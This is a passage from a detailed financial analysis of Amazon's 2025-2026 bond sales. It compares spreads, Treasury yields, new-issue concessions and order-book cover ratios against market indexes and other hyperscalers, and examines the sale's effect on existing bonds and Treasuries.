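| 5 years | 40 | 55 | 55 | +15 | 0 |
| 10 years | 55 | 75 | 80 | +20 | +5 |
| 30 years | 75 | 105 | 110 | +30 | +5 |
| 40 years | 85 | 118 | 125 | +33 | +7 |

At least four-fifths of the total widening on the 10-, 30- and 40-year notes came before March, as did all of the widening on the shorter notes. Amazon's credit ratings were the same in July as in November, even though its spreads had widened.

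Spreads widened most on the long-term notes. In November, the spread on the 40-year notes was 55 basis points higher than on the three-year notes, and by July the difference was 85. Amazon's existing businesses can almost certainly repay a three-year loan even if its new data centers disappoint. Repayment over 40 years depends much more on how the company changes.

The extra spread costs Amazon little. The five July tranches in the table add up to $18.5 billion. Amazon would have paid about $6 million a year less on them at March's spreads, and about $44 million less at November's.

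The DESK reported a larger increase, with the weighted average spread on Amazon's debt rising from 38.1 to 76.8 basis points in a year. Amazon's debt grew by about $90 billion over the same period, and many of the new bonds have long maturities, which carry wider spreads. The average would therefore have risen even if the spread at each maturity had stayed the same. Comparing notes of equal maturity avoids this problem. The 30-year spread rose by a little under half between November and July.

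### How much of the increase came from Treasuries?

Amazon's total borrowing cost rose much more after March than its spreads did, because Treasury yields went up. The ten-year notes show the change most clearly:

| Ten-year notes | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's yield | 4.681% | about 4.90% | 5.341% |
| Treasury benchmark | 4.131% | about 4.15% | 4.541% |
| Spread | 0.55 points | 0.75 points | 0.80 points |

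Amazon's ten-year yield rose by about 22 basis points between November and March, 20 of which came from the wider spread. It rose another 44 basis points between March and July, about 39 from higher Treasury yields and only 5 from the spread. On the $4.5 billion of ten-year notes that Amazon sold in July, the increase since March costs about $20 million a year, and the wider spread accounts for just over $2 million of that.

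The 30-year notes followed a similar pattern, although more of the increase in yield came from the wider spread. They yielded 5.483% in November, when the benchmark Treasury yielded 4.733%. In July, Amazon set the coupon at 6.100%. Its coupons are usually set in steps of 0.05 percentage points, slightly below the yield, so the July yield was probably between 6.10% and 6.15%, or 62 to 67 basis points higher than in November. The wider spread accounted for 35 basis points of that increase, and higher Treasury yields accounted for the other 27 to 32.

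Only 5 of those 35 basis points came after March. The ten-year Treasury yield barely moved between November and March. If the same was true of the 30-year yield, then rising Treasury yields added roughly 30 basis points to Amazon's 30-year borrowing cost between March and July, about six times as much as the wider spread did.

Higher Treasury yields caused most of the increase in Amazon's coupons on short notes. Its three-year coupon rose 70 basis points between November and July, from 3.900% to 4.600%, but the spread widened by only 10 basis points. Across the five tranches, Amazon pays about $125 million a year more than it would at November's coupons, and around a third of this comes from wider spreads.

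A bond's yield is exactly the Treasury yield plus the spread, but the two parts can affect each other. Companies that sell bonds compete with the government for the same investors' money, so heavy corporate borrowing can push Treasury yields up too. Fortune (2026) made this argument in March, after companies sold a record $65 billion of investment-grade bonds in a single day, $37 billion of it from Amazon. The article said the surge in corporate debt was forcing the government to offer investors better terms just as the war with Iran was adding to its deficit.

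Gerut reported that Bank of America saw a similar effect on the day of the July sale, which the bank thought had helped raise the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points. There were other causes that week. IR+M's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026), a note from an American bond manager, attributed the rise in Treasury yields to turbulent energy markets and tensions between the United States and Iran. Even if Amazon had caused all 8 basis points, the other 31 of the 39 would need another explanation. Borrowing by technology companies may have contributed to those as well, but the terms of the bond sale don't show how much.

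### Did other companies' spreads widen too?

Amazon's spreads could have widened simply because investors were demanding more from every company. Market averages show that they were not. ICE BofA, a family of bond indexes, publishes the average spread on many groups of US corporate bonds:

| Spread (basis points) | November 2025 | 10 March 2026 | Before the July sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds with up to three years left | 53 | 55 | 46 (30 June) |
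| Bonds rated BBB | about 107 | 106 | 92 (29 May) |
| Amazon's new three-year notes | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The figures for short bonds come from FRED's *ICE BofA 1-3 Year US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. For BBB bonds, the November figure comes from 9fin, a debt-market news service, and the March figure from YCharts' *US Corporate BBB Option-Adjusted Spread*. The May reading, the lowest in the index's recent history, comes from *Investment Grade Bond Statistics 2026* (2026).

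From November to March, the average spread on these bonds moved by no more than 2 basis points, while Amazon's rose by 10 to 33, so nearly all of Amazon's widening in that period was specific to Amazon or to companies like it. Spreads across the market were not unusually low in November, either. YCharts' *US Corporate Master Option-Adjusted Spread* puts the average for all investment-grade bonds at 84 basis points on the day of Amazon's November sale, up from 74 in early October.

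Amazon paid a spread of 40 basis points on its three-year notes in both March and July, but its terms worsened relative to the market. The average spread on short investment-grade bonds fell by 9 basis points over that period. Amazon's three-year spread was 23 basis points below that average in November, 15 below in March and 6 below in July.

Longer bonds show the same pattern. The average spread on corporate bonds with seven to ten years left fell from 98 basis points on the day of Amazon's March sale to 89 by mid-May, according to YCharts' *US Corporate 7-10 Year Option-Adjusted Spread*. Amazon's ten-year spread rose from 75 to 80. Hoffman had pointed out this contrast on the day of the July sale, based on the price talk. The average investment-grade spread did not widen in early July. IR+M reported that it was 74 basis points on 9 July, unchanged for the month, as measured by a separate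 Bloomberg index.

These comparisons are better for measuring changes in spreads than their levels. Most companies in the indexes have lower ratings than Amazon, and the short-bond index includes bonds with only a year or two left. The indexes also track bonds that are already trading, while Amazon's figures are spreads at issue, which include any extra yield needed to sell the new notes.

The timing of the March sale also helped Amazon. In the six days after the sale, the average spread on short bonds rose from 55 to 67 basis points, then fell back over the spring. If Amazon had waited a week, it would probably have paid more, and the July spreads might then have looked like an improvement.

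### How did Amazon compare with other hyperscalers?

A Reuters analysis of data from LSEG, a financial data company, gives the median issue spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together. Murugaboopathy reported these changes between 2025 and 2026:

| Maturity | Median spread in 2025 (basis points) | Median spread in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 | 40 |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 |
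| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |

Amazon's three-year spreads matched the group's median in both years. On long bonds, it paid much smaller spreads than the group in November, at 75 basis points for 30 years and 85 for 40. In July it paid 110 for 30 years, slightly below the 2026 median, and 125 for 40, slightly above it. Amazon's long spreads rose by 35 to 40 basis points, while the group's median rose by less than 10.

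This suggests that Amazon lost much of its advantage over other hyperscalers on long bonds. The comparison is rough, though, because a median depends on both which companies sold bonds each year and what each paid. Oracle has a much lower credit rating than the other three, so the median would be higher in a year when it sold a larger share of the bonds. The Reuters figures for 2026 also include Amazon's sales.

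### What were the "18 to 21 basis points of extra yield"?

Gerut wrote that Amazon had to offer "18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds", but her article does not say what she was comparing the yield with. It can't have been the yield or spread in March, because the spreads on the 30- and 40-year notes had widened by only 5 and 7 basis points since then. They had widened by 35 and 40 basis points since November, which doesn't match her figures either.

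The range of 18 to 21 basis points most likely refers to the new-issue concession, the extra yield on the new notes over Amazon's comparable existing bonds. Gerut's article draws heavily on a Bank of America note, and banks routinely estimate concessions when they assess a sale. Other estimates of the concession are fairly close. Informa's *And Then There Was One More*, a market report from the week of the sale, put it at roughly 13 to 19 basis points across the deal, and IR+M put it at more than 10. Both estimates would be consistent with 18 to 21 on the longest notes if the concession was larger on those.

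None of these reports confirms what Bank of America measured, so this reading remains an inference. Gerut's range also happens to include the 20 basis points that the banks cut from the spread on the 40-year notes after the opening price talk. But the range probably doesn't refer to that cut, because "extra yield" would not normally describe a change that reduced what investors earned.

The published estimates may differ because one analyst averaged all eight tranches while another looked only at the long ones. Amazon's older bonds also weakened after news of the sale came out, so comparing the new notes with the previous evening's prices would give a larger concession than using prices from the afternoon.

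If the 18 to 21 basis points were a concession, subtracting them from the issue spreads shows where Amazon's existing long bonds had been trading:

| Basis points | 30-year notes | 40-year notes |
|---|---|---|
| July issue spread | 110 | 125 |
| Minus the concession | 18 to 21 | 18 to 21 |
| Implied spread on existing bonds | 89 to 92 | 104 to 107 |
| March issue spread | 105 | 118 |
| Change since March | −13 to −16 | −11 to −14 |

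The spread on the 30-year notes Amazon sold in March tightened from 105 basis points to about 90 by early July, which suggests investors had become more willing to hold its long bonds. Amazon then had to offer 110 basis points to sell another $4 billion.

The conclusion that the spreads had tightened holds as long as the true concession was more than 5 basis points on the 30-year notes and more than 7 on the 40-year notes. Every published estimate is higher than that, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Bank of America's exact figure. With Informa's range, the existing 30-year bonds would have traded at 91 to 97 basis points, still well below their March issue spread.

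Some of that tightening probably happened because buyers got a good price in March. IR+M noted at the time that companies were paying higher concessions in a week when they sold more than $100 billion of investment-grade bonds. The *New Supply Report* (2026) from G-255, a small bond research firm, called Amazon's March notes "attractively priced". When a company sells bonds cheaply, their spreads tend to tighten afterwards as investors who missed the sale buy them. The general fall in corporate spreads during the spring would also have helped.

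The concession also explains how Amazon's new bonds could look worse against the market after March while its existing bonds did well. Spreads on the existing bonds had narrowed along with the market's, but the extra yield Amazon offered to sell the July notes more than offset that improvement.

### Was the concession unusually large?

The average concession for most of the first half of 2026 was 2.51 basis points, according to Informa, so Amazon's was at least five times as large. The average rose to 7 basis points in the week of Amazon's sale, which suggests that other borrowers had to pay more too. Deere Funding Canada, a finance company owned by the tractor maker John Deere, paid a concession of 9 basis points that Friday on an issue of only $300 million.

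The weekly average probably includes Amazon's own deal, which would have raised it. Amazon's $25 billion sale may also have raised borrowing costs for the companies that followed it that week. Even so, Amazon's concession was roughly two to three times the weekly average, so general market conditions account for only part of it.

Murugaboopathy also reports from the LSEG data that the median concession on hyperscaler deals rose about fivefold, from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026. The article adds that the latest reading is "based on an Amazon transaction", so the 2026 figure may describe a single Amazon sale and be weak evidence of what Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had to pay. It supports the view that Amazon's concession was large, though 12 basis points is below Gerut's range and just below Informa's.

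### What did the concession cost Amazon?

The 30- and 40-year notes together raised $6.25 billion. A concession of 18 to 21 basis points on that amount costs Amazon $11.3 million to $13.1 million a year, about 3% of the interest on those notes. If Gerut's "longest bonds" also included the $2.75 billion of 20-year notes, the cost would be $16.2 million to $18.9 million a year.

Informa estimates a concession of 13 to 19 basis points across the whole deal. On all $24.25 billion of fixed-rate notes, that comes to a larger total of $32 million to $46 million a year. All of these sums are too small, relative to Amazon's spending plans, to make it reconsider building a data center.

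Over time, however, the concession would cost between $378 million and $441 million by 2066 on the 30- and 40-year notes alone. Because most of those payments are decades away, their present value is only about $160 million to $185 million, using the bonds' durations of roughly 14 to 15. That is roughly how much more investors would have paid for the same notes if Amazon had sold them at the yields on its existing bonds.

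Amazon can't easily cut this cost by repaying early if its spreads narrow. Under the term sheet for its November notes, redeeming them any time until shortly before maturity requires Amazon to pay at least the present value of the remaining payments, discounted at a rate close to the Treasury yield. For the 30-year notes, that rate is 15 basis points above the Treasury yield, compared with a spread of 75 when Amazon sold them. If Treasury yields were the same as on the day of the sale, Amazon would have to pay about $1,090 to redeem each $1,000 note. Large companies commonly include such a clause in their bonds, and similar terms on the July notes would leave Amazon paying July's spreads for most of the notes' lives.

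## How weak was investor demand?

Relative to the amount of bonds on sale, investors' final orders in July were about half what they had been in March. Press accounts gave both smaller and larger falls, because some of them compared the peak order book of one sale with the final order book of the other. The following table keeps the two apart and adds the November 2025 sale:

| Amazon's dollar sales | Bonds sold | Peak orders | Peak cover ratio | Final orders | Final cover ratio | Orders lost |
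|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15 billion | about $80 billion | 5.3 | about $40 billion | 2.7 | about 50% |
| March 2026 | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | $119 billion | 3.2 | 6% |
| July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | $41 billion | 1.6 | 34% |

The July figures come from GlobalCapital and the March peak from Transport Topics. The final March order book comes from *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), a note from the American business of the Japanese bank MUFG. The final November book is an estimate, because *US IG Wrap*, a market report by Hoffman and Laniyan for 9fin, gives only approximate figures: initial orders of around $80 billion, of which around half were lost.

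In Fortune, Gerut compared July's peak ratio of 2.5 with March's final ratio of 3.2, and Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, repeated the comparison in the same magazine nine days later. Murugaboopathy, writing for Reuters, made the opposite mismatch, using ratios from research reports compiled by the data firm AlphaSense. The size of the fall depends heavily on which figures are paired (the percentages use unrounded ratios):

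| Comparison | March | July | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune: March final, July peak | 3.2 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Peak with peak | 3.4 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Final with final | 3.2 | 1.6 | 49% |
| Reuters: March peak, July final | 3.4 | 1.6 | 52% |

Fortune understated the fall in demand and Reuters overstated it, though Reuters came much closer to the final-book figure. The final book is the better measure because it counts the orders investors kept at the spread Amazon paid, while the peak book depends partly on how generous the banks' opening offer was.

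Two other figures in the press can be misleading. TTNews reported that July's peak orders were about half of March's, which is true in dollars, but the July sale was about a third smaller. The $158 billion of demand that IFR reported for March includes orders for Amazon's euro bonds.

Amazon's ratio of peak orders to bonds sold fell from each sale to the next, but its ratio of final orders to bonds sold rose between November and March before halving in July. Final orders were about $40 billion in both November and July, but in July the spreads were 10 to 40 basis points wider and Amazon had $10 billion more to sell.

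### Why did a third of the orders leave?

Orders fell by about $21 billion in July when the banks cut the spreads by 20 to 25 basis points. On the 40-year notes, a cut of 20 basis points means paying about 3% more for the same income. Some investors had wanted the notes only at or near the opening spread.

A banker told Hoffman and Laniyan in November that investors become more sensitive to price as a new bond's yield approaches that of comparable bonds. He added that people expected another Amazon deal the next year. An investor who can buy similar Amazon bonds from a dealer, or wait for the next sale, has little reason to buy new ones that yield only slightly more.

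Hotchkiss and colleagues measure this sensitivity by dividing the percentage fall in the order book by the cut in the spread. The average bond in their sample lost about 0.8% of its orders for each basis point. Amazon's July sale lost 1.4% to 1.7% per basis point, roughly twice as much. In March, when the banks cut the spread on the longest notes by 25 basis points, the loss was only about 0.2% per basis point. Sun (2025) reported that in the November sale the spread on the 40-year notes fell by 30 basis points while orders halved, a loss of about 1.7% per basis point, similar to July's. The comparisons are rough because the study measures each bond separately, while the Amazon figures cover whole sales.

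Price-sensitive investors can help a borrower, because if a little extra yield attracts many more orders, the banks can fill the book without offering much of a discount. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that borrowers facing such investors usually sold their bonds on better terms. Amazon's investors in July were price-sensitive, but they placed fewer orders to begin with, so the company still had to pay a large concession.

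If orders had kept falling at the same rate as the banks cut the spread, the remaining $16 billion surplus would have run out after another 15 to 19 basis points of cuts. That is close to Informa's estimate of the concession, 13 to 19 basis points, which suggests that investors would have bought barely $25 billion of notes at the spreads on Amazon's existing bonds. This assumes that every order was genuine. The surplus would have run out sooner if investors had inflated their orders.

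Banks could avoid these losses by announcing a fixed size and spread at the start, so that the most price-sensitive investors would never place an order. But GlobalCapital's *Waiting for the drop* points out that borrowers in volatile markets can't be sure of the right price in advance. They prefer to collect orders first, and then either tighten the spread or sell more bonds at a wider one.

### How reliable is the cover ratio?

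Order books overstate real demand when investors ask for more bonds than they want. SUERF (2023), a publication of a European network of economists and central bankers, describes how investors enlarge their orders when they expect to receive only part of them. If the banks then tighten the price quickly, investors infer that others have also placed large orders, and may increase their own again.

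Amazon sold bonds equal to 31% of final orders in March and 61% in July. If the banks had filled every order in proportion, an investor who wanted $10 million of notes would have had to order about $32 million in March but only about $16 million in July. If every investor had predicted this and ordered accordingly, real demand would have matched supply in both sales, even though the cover ratio was about twice as high in March. Investors cannot predict allocations that well, but the example shows why a halved ratio does not mean that they wanted half as many bonds.

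Inflated orders may also help explain why the July book shrank so quickly. Investors who order three times the amount they want risk receiving all of it, so those who had inflated their orders had reason to cut them once the book looked thin.

Banks try to remove excess orders before they allocate the bonds, but even a "scrubbed" final order book may be inflated, according to a handbook from the International Capital Market Association, a trade body (ICMA, 2022).

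Some investors order bonds planning to resell them at once, which is called flipping. A large concession attracts more of these investors, as SUERF's *Investor demand in syndicated bond issuances* explains. Nikolova and Wang (2022), in *Corporate Bond Flipping*, studied the trades of 998 insurance groups in 8,004 investment-grade bonds issued between 2002 and 2018. At least one insurer resold its bonds within two days in 62% of the offerings, but insurers together resold only 6% of what they received. For all investors, the upper limit on resales was about 9% of the offering. Flippers probably account for a larger share of orders than of bonds allocated, because banks give less profitable allocations to insurers they have seen reselling.

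The ratio of orders to bonds sold also depends on how much Amazon chooses to sell. In March, it initially planned to sell $25 billion to $30 billion of dollar bonds, then raised the amount to $37 billion. If it had stopped at $25 billion with the same final orders, the ratio would have been 4.8 instead of 3.2, and July's 1.6 would have looked even worse. The dollar value of final orders fell 66% between March and July, although the July spreads were the same or slightly wider at every maturity the two sales shared.

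A borrower can also attract more orders by offering a higher yield. Hotchkiss and colleagues give the COVID-19 crisis as an example. Cover ratios were exceptionally high then, but companies were selling their bonds at steep discounts because banks wanted a large cushion of orders in case investors dropped out. Conversely, a low ratio can simply mean that the borrower offered a low yield. In July, however, Amazon had a below-average cover ratio and still paid an above-average concession, so weak demand is the more likely cause.

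A large order book also doesn't guarantee that investors will want to keep the bonds. SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, drew $90 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds in June, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Within a month, the bonds' spreads had widened by up to 66 basis points.

### How did July compare with other bond sales?

In 2026, orders for American investment-grade bonds averaged about four times the amount sold, according to Bloomberg data in TTNews. Amazon's July sale fell well short of that, whether measured by peak or final orders. Informa found a similar average of 4.02 for the first half of the year but only 3.17 in the week of Amazon's sale, so other borrowers also attracted fewer orders relative to the amount sold that week. Neither source specifies whether its average uses peak or final orders.

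Amazon's ratio of orders to bonds offered had been below average in March too, when the average for the year so far was 4.1. A very large sale needs far more orders than a small one to reach such a ratio. Amazon would have needed $100 billion of orders to reach a ratio of four in July. On MUFG's March list of the largest final order books on record, Amazon's own $119 billion ranked first and the ninth-largest was $101 billion. Deere Funding Canada needed only $900 million of orders that Friday to cover its small issue three times.

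Frequent borrowing may also reduce demand. Krebbers (2022), in *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds*, found that investors placed smaller orders for bonds from companies that sold them very often or were new to the market.

A comparison with other hyperscalers partly avoids the problem of size. *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026), a note from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reported that the hyperscalers' cover ratio fell from nearly five in February to below two in July. Ma added that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point over the same period. Most of the decline was therefore specific to the hyperscalers.

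But Apollo's July figure probably reflects Amazon's sale alone. When Apollo published its note on 15 July, no other large hyperscaler bond sale had been reported that month. Its ratio of less than two also fits only Amazon's final orders, since the ratio at their peak was 2.5. Apollo cites "reported investor orders" but doesn't say whether these are peak or final orders. If its February figure used peak orders, the note overstated the fall in the same way as Reuters did.

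Peak order books are available for several of the largest dollar sales, which makes a consistent comparison possible:

| Sale | Bonds sold | Peak orders | Peak cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $15 billion | $80 billion | 5.3 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2 |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 |
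| Meta, April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 |

The Meta figures come from Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026), Oracle's from GlobalCapital, and Alphabet's from The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Ratios fell between February and July, then recovered most of the decline with Alphabet's sale a month later. Amazon's result looks more like an unusually weak sale than a new norm for the group.

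*Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), a report from the American bank BNY, reached a similar conclusion about bonds with maturities of 20 years or more. Amazon's cover ratio on these was as low as 1.4, but demand for the other hyperscalers' long bonds held up through the year. BNY also acknowledged that the apparent trend depends on the order in which the companies sold. If Amazon had sold after Alphabet instead of before it, the same two ratios would have looked like a late collapse instead of a recovery.

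### Was it the weakest sale since Meta's?

Gerut reported Bank of America's view that the July sale was the weakest by any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. The bank was comparing "overall new-issue performance", though Gerut mentioned its view directly after the cover ratios, which could suggest a ranking by demand. Relative to the amount of bonds sold, demand was far weaker for Amazon's July sale than for Meta's, which had one of the largest order books ever. Meta's orders peaked at $125 billion and ended at $116 billion, or 3.9 times the amount sold.

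Gerut's article does not define "performance", which bond traders usually use to mean how a new bond's spread moves once trading begins. Bank of America may have meant that, or it may have combined several measures, such as the concession and the size of the order book. Either way, the ranking does not show that investors' orders were the weakest since October.

Amazon sold all $25 billion of the bonds it offered and received orders for $16 billion more. GlobalCapital wrote that a $41 billion order book would be a triumph for most borrowers, and Informa described the sale as "not a failed reception". Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back", but it did not consider the resistance too significant and described demand as robust.

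## How did the sale affect bonds that were already trading?

Investors who already owned bonds from Amazon and its rivals lost money on 7 July. Bank of America estimated that hyperscalers' spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, according to Gerut, who does not give the maturities. Sage Advisory, an American investment firm quoted by Murugaboopathy, found that the sale widened the spread on a 30-year bond Amazon had issued earlier in the year by about 20 basis points.

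The average investment-grade spread, by contrast, was the same on 9 July as at the start of the month, according to IR+M. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), a commentary from a London bond manager, puts the share of Amazon, its main rivals and SpaceX at about 4.5% of a broad index of US corporate bonds. If all their spreads had widened by 15 basis points and no others had moved, the average would have risen by less than 1 basis point. The flat average therefore suggests that most other companies' bonds hardly reacted.

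The duration rule turns Sage's figure into a loss. A 30-year Amazon bond yielding about 6% has a duration of roughly 14, so a spread 20 basis points wider gives:

−14 × 0.20 = −2.8%, or about $28,000 on a $1 million holding.

Before the sale, Amazon's existing 30-year bonds probably traded at a spread of about 90 basis points, which earned the same investor $9,000 a year more than Treasuries would have. The loss equaled about three years of that extra income.

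Holders of existing hyperscaler bonds together lost much more than the sale cost Amazon, though only on paper unless they sold. Sage put the group's dollar debt at more than $360 billion. Much of it is long-term. TwentyFour Asset Management found that 41% of hyperscalers' recent bonds had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the index. If the average duration was about 8 years, a widening of 6 to 15 basis points would have cut the value of the group's bonds by roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. The concession on Amazon's 30- and 40-year notes had a present value of less than $200 million.

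### How a new sale moves old bonds

A new bond affects old ones most directly through its price. Suppose an investor owns Amazon's old 30-year bond at a spread of 90 basis points, and Amazon then offers a nearly identical one at 110. The investor could earn about $2,000 more a year on each $1 million by switching to the new bond. Other owners can make the same switch, and nobody has reason to buy the old bond at its old price, so its price falls until the two bonds offer about the same yield.

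The July figures fit this account closely. Amazon's existing 30-year bonds had probably been trading at 89 to 92 basis points. Adding Sage's 20 basis points gives 109 to 112, and Amazon sold the new notes at 110, so the old bonds apparently moved all the way to the new price. The new notes were therefore a bargain only compared with the previous day's prices, because the old bonds were about as cheap by the time investors owned the new ones.

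Dealers mark down existing bonds before the final terms of a new deal are set. Once the banks announce a large deal with generous price talk, a dealer who pays the previous day's price for a similar bond is likely to lose money on it. Bonds from Alphabet or Meta fall too, though usually by less than Amazon's own, because many investors treat them as substitutes.

A fully invested fund must sell something to buy $50 million of new notes, and similar bonds are a natural choice. If it sells Alphabet bonds to buy Amazon's, its total exposure to hyperscalers stays the same, which matters to funds that limit how much they hold in one industry. When many funds sell the same kind of bond at once, its spread widens.

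A surprise sale can also convince investors that hyperscalers will borrow more than they had assumed. If it does, they will want a wider spread on existing bonds before the extra borrowing takes place. JPMorgan's strategists gave this explanation a week after the Amazon sale, when spreads were still wide. Ma quotes them as saying investors were trying to "rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance".

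Hedging affects Treasury yields rather than spreads. Some buyers want the extra yield on a corporate bond but not the risk that interest rates will rise. They buy the bond and sell a Treasury of similar maturity, so if Treasury yields rise, they lose money on the bond but make money on the Treasury. Dealers holding corporate bonds do the same. Before a bond sale, a company can also arrange a "rate lock" with a bank, which pays the company if Treasury yields rise before it fixes the terms. The bank covers its risk by selling Treasuries, then buys them back after the bond sale. This selling can push up Treasury yields, which lowers the price of every bond that investors value against them, including bonds from companies with no connection to AI.

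Sage said that each very large earlier deal had pushed spreads wider before they settled and narrowed modestly, which suggests that the effect partly fades.

### Amazon's Canadian sale in June

Funds sold Alphabet bonds and long-dated utility bonds to buy into Amazon's C$14 billion sale on 8 June, according to Dhruv Mallick, head of credit at the investment manager Leith Wheeler, who is cited in Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*. Alphabet's bonds were an obvious substitute for Amazon's. The utilities were unrelated to cloud computing, but their bonds were high quality and had long maturities, like Amazon's largest tranche.

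That tranche, C$4.75 billion due in 2056, was larger than the C$3 billion of 30-year bonds that the Canadian government usually sells at a time. Etienne Bordeleau, a portfolio manager at Ninepoint Partners, said that Canada's long-dated government bonds did "massively" worse than comparable Treasuries on the day of the sale, though he did not give a figure. Comparing them with Treasuries removes most of the effect of global news, so this is fairly good evidence that the sale, or hedging around it, weakened Canadian government bonds.

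The sale had little effect on Canadian corporate bonds, even though it was equal to roughly 13% of all the corporate bonds sold in Canada in the previous year. The average investment-grade spread widened by about 2 basis points the next day, to 84.5, which was still more than 30% below its five-year average.

The timing probably helped. Transport Topics reported that Canadian investors were due to receive more than C$20 billion of interest payments in the first half of June, so many had cash to invest. The average duration of a widely used Canadian bond index was also about to lengthen, giving funds that follow it a reason to buy long bonds. Even so, Chris Whelan of TD Securities expected each new deal to "feel a bit heavier for the next month".

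### Did the sale raise Treasury yields?

Bank of America said that the July sale helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points, but Newsquawk's *TREASURY WRAP*, a daily summary from a market-news service, attributed that day's rise mainly to oil. Iran had reportedly attacked several commercial ships, including two tankers, near the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States revoked Iran's licenses to sell oil. Higher oil prices tend to raise inflation, which makes fixed interest payments worth less, so investors demand higher yields.

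Newsquawk suggested that Amazon's bond sale may have added to the pressure on Treasuries, because banks might have been selling them to hedge a rate lock.

The size of the increase depends on when one measures it. Newsquawk's figures show the ten-year yield rising 6.2 basis points, from 4.471% to 4.533%. The benchmark yield in Amazon's term sheet was 4.541%, 7 basis points above the previous day's level. Bank of America may have calculated its 8-basis-point increase when the yield was slightly higher that day.

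Yields at other maturities give a rough idea of how much Amazon could have contributed:

| Treasury maturity | Rise in yield on 7 July (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 5.6 |
| 5 years | 5.6 |
| 7 years | 5.8 |
| 10 years | 6.2 |
| 20 years | 6.1 |
| 30 years | 5.7 |

Amazon sold no two-year notes, yet the ten-year yield rose only 0.8 basis points more than the two-year yield. If the sale had been the main cause, the gap should have been larger, because longer-term bonds carry more interest-rate risk per dollar and need more hedging. Amazon's sale may therefore account for as little as 1 basis point of the rise. This comparison could understate the sale's effect, because selling at one maturity spreads to others as traders look for bargains. Oil could also have affected two-year yields more than ten-year yields, which would hide a larger contribution from Amazon.

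Treasury yields kept rising after Amazon had fixed its terms, when banks would have been buying back any Treasuries they had sold for a rate lock. On the morning of 8 July, Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026) linked further selling to a jump in oil prices. Bartha's *U.S., European Government Bond Yields Rise* reported that ten-year yields in the United States, Germany and Britain reached four-week highs that day after President Trump said the ceasefire with Iran was over. An American bond sale can hardly explain a simultaneous rise in all three countries.

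Bank of America claimed only that the sale "helped", which is plausible. TwentyFour Asset Management takes a similar view of hyperscaler borrowing over the whole year. It says large sales of 30-year bonds add to the pressure, but considers government deficits, persistent inflation and weaker Japanese demand for Treasuries more important causes of high long-term yields.

### Losses on Nvidia's and SpaceX's bonds

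Buyers of two other very large bond sales had lost money in the three weeks before Amazon's. Nvidia raised $25 billion on 15 June. It had planned to sell $20 billion but increased the amount after orders reached about $85 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $25B bond deal sends investors a clear signal*. Like Amazon's, the deal surprised investors. A source quoted in *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*, a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia, said that Nvidia's main aim was to establish a market price for its debt, not to pay for capital expenditure, and that it limited the sale to keep its spreads low.

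By 26 June, spreads on Nvidia's 20- and 30-year bonds were about 8 basis points wider than at issue, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Buyers of those bonds had lost about 1% of their money relative to Treasuries in less than two weeks.

SpaceX's bonds did much worse. The company sold $25 billion on 23 June, with a spread of 175 basis points on the 30-year bonds. Within three days, one large dealer was quoting those bonds up to 28 basis points wider, a loss of about 3.6%, which equals two years of the extra income they pay over Treasuries. Across the whole sale, paper losses relative to Treasuries had reached about $305 million by the end of the second day after pricing. Traders told Bloomberg they could not recall another recent deal weakening so sharply. The bonds kept falling, and Ma reported that by mid-July they were trading at levels comparable to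 junk debt.

SpaceX was a riskier borrower than Amazon. Its ratings were in the BBB tier, and S&P expected it to spend more cash than it brought in through 2030, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Its share price had also fallen sharply just before the sale. Traders suspected that many buyers had wanted a quick profit and sold as soon as the price dropped. The losses are therefore weak evidence about Amazon's ability to repay its debt. Not every technology bond lost value, and spreads on the longer bonds Alphabet sold in February had narrowed by late June.

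Losses like these can still reduce orders for the next sale. After two large deals in which spreads widened once trading began, flippers have less reason to place an order, and long-term investors learn that they may get a better price by waiting. For example, the banks cut the spread on SpaceX's 30-year bonds as orders came in, but the price later fell, and an investor who had refused the final terms could have bought the bonds a few days later at about the spread first offered.

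Investors who remembered losses on earlier bonds had good reason to cancel their orders when the banks cut Amazon's spreads on 7 July, and about a third of the orders disappeared. The timing is consistent with those losses being the reason, but doesn't prove it. On the day of the SpaceX sale, Treasury & Risk had suggested that losses on Nvidia's bonds might make investors more cautious, yet orders for SpaceX's bonds still peaked at almost $90 billion. If past losses did affect demand in July, the much larger losses on SpaceX's bonds probably mattered most.

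### Why did 78 of 91 bonds yield more than at issue?

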